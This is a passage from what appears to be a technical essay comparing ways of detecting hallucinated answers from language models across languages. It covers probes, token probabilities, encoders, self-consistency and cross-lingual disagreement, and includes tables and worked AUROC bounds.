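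The encoder had a large advantage because its input included the Wikipedia passage as well as the question and answer. It could check the answer for contradictions with the passage, while the other methods had only signs of the answering model's uncertainty. In use, a system would first have to find a suitable passage for each question, so the encoder is as much an alternative to Rowen's web search as to its disagreement check.

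Training on all 14 languages together gave higher average precision in each language than training on that language alone. In Arabic, it rose from 57 to 71. The combined training set includes examples in the test language, so this result doesn't show whether training only on other languages would be enough. The improvement agrees with the January study, where training on all the languages largely removed the losses on capitals.

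### What each approach needs and misses

| Approach | Access needed | Marked answers for training | Extra work per answer | Where it works best | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | The model's internal activity | Hundreds to thousands | Almost none | Languages with marked answers | Errors on unfamiliar kinds of question |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | None | None | Tested in a few well-resourced languages | Confident errors |
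| Encoder such as mmBERT | Text and a relevant passage | About 64,000 in PsiloQA | A search and one pass through a small model | The 14 languages in PsiloQA | Errors the passage doesn't cover |
| Self-consistency check | Text | None | About ten requests | Any language the model writes well | Errors repeated in every sample |
| Cross-lingual disagreement | Text | None | Three requests or more | Pairs with an accurate target language | Errors shared by both languages |

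Every approach also needs some labelled answers to choose a cut-off. The table leaves out accuracy because most published figures come from different questions and models.

A probe could in principle catch an error that the model repeats in every language, because the probe learns from marked answers and doesn't need the answers to vary. The CrossHallu results give some support for this, since the detectors trained and tested in one language scored between 0.65 and 0.83 even on TruthfulQA's misconceptions. But none of these studies counts shared errors separately, so the probes may have caught mostly other errors.

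Unlike a disagreement check, a probe is trained on a set of questions, and it can do worse when tested on a different set. Alansari and colleagues also trained detectors on HalluScore, another set of Arabic questions, and tested them on the Arabic TruthfulQA. AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.44 for ALLaM-7B, but by at most 0.07 for the other five models.

### A partial comparison on the same questions

No published study seems to score cross-lingual disagreement and a hidden-state probe on the same questions. But the accuracies in the January study limit how well a single comparison between English and another language could have detected hallucinations in that study.

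The 70-billion-parameter Llama model named the capital correctly 86% of the time in English and 31% in Urdu. If Urdu answers check the English ones, at most 31 of every 86 right English answers can escape a flag. Even if the check caught every English error, averaging that share with a recall of 1 gives

AUROC ≤ (1 + 31/86) / 2 = 0.68

Now let the English answers check the Urdu ones. Both answers must be right on at least 86 + 31 − 100 = 17 of every 100 questions. If the overlap is that small, English is right on every question that Urdu gets wrong, so the check catches every error and

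AUROC = (1 + 17/31) / 2 = 0.77

A larger overlap would only raise this figure. The next table uses the same reasoning for all four languages, except that in German the worst case is the largest possible overlap. The English probe scored 0.80.

| Language | Accuracy | Checking English answers against it, at most | Checking its answers against English, at least | Probe in this language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
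| German | 74% | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Hindi | 44% | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Bengali | 37% | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Urdu | 31% | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Comparing an English answer with a single answer in Hindi, Bengali or Urdu couldn't have matched the probe. Comparing an answer in one of those languages with an English one would have beaten the probe, but the user might do better still to take the English answer, as with Jev's Yoruba verdicts. The limits for German are too wide to show whether the comparison or the probe would have done better.

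These limits assume that a judge compares the answers without error, which is hard when place names are written in different scripts. The accuracies are also uncertain, because the study's automatic marking agreed with people on only about 80% of a sample of capitals in the four languages. Most of the disagreements arose because it rejected right answers with variant spellings. Such mistakes would also have lowered the probes' scores.

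### The comparison still to run

A proper test would add two detectors, a probe and the probability of the answer's tokens, to the equal-budget comparison between one language and several. Every detector would score the same source answers to the same closed-book questions. A separate count of errors shared across languages would show whether the probe detects these errors, which disagreement can't.

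Developers would benefit most from knowing whether combining disagreement with a probe's score detects errors better than the probe alone. If the two mostly flag the same errors, anyone who can read the model's hidden states has little reason to translate questions as well. If they flag different errors, a system could run the probe on every answer and use a second language only when the probe's score is unclear.

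Much of the data needed to test disagreement against these detectors already exists. Kyriakou and colleagues graded two models' MKQA answers in six languages and scored them with probes and token probabilities. A judge could compare those answers across languages to give a first estimate of how well a single comparison detects hallucination, without querying either model again.
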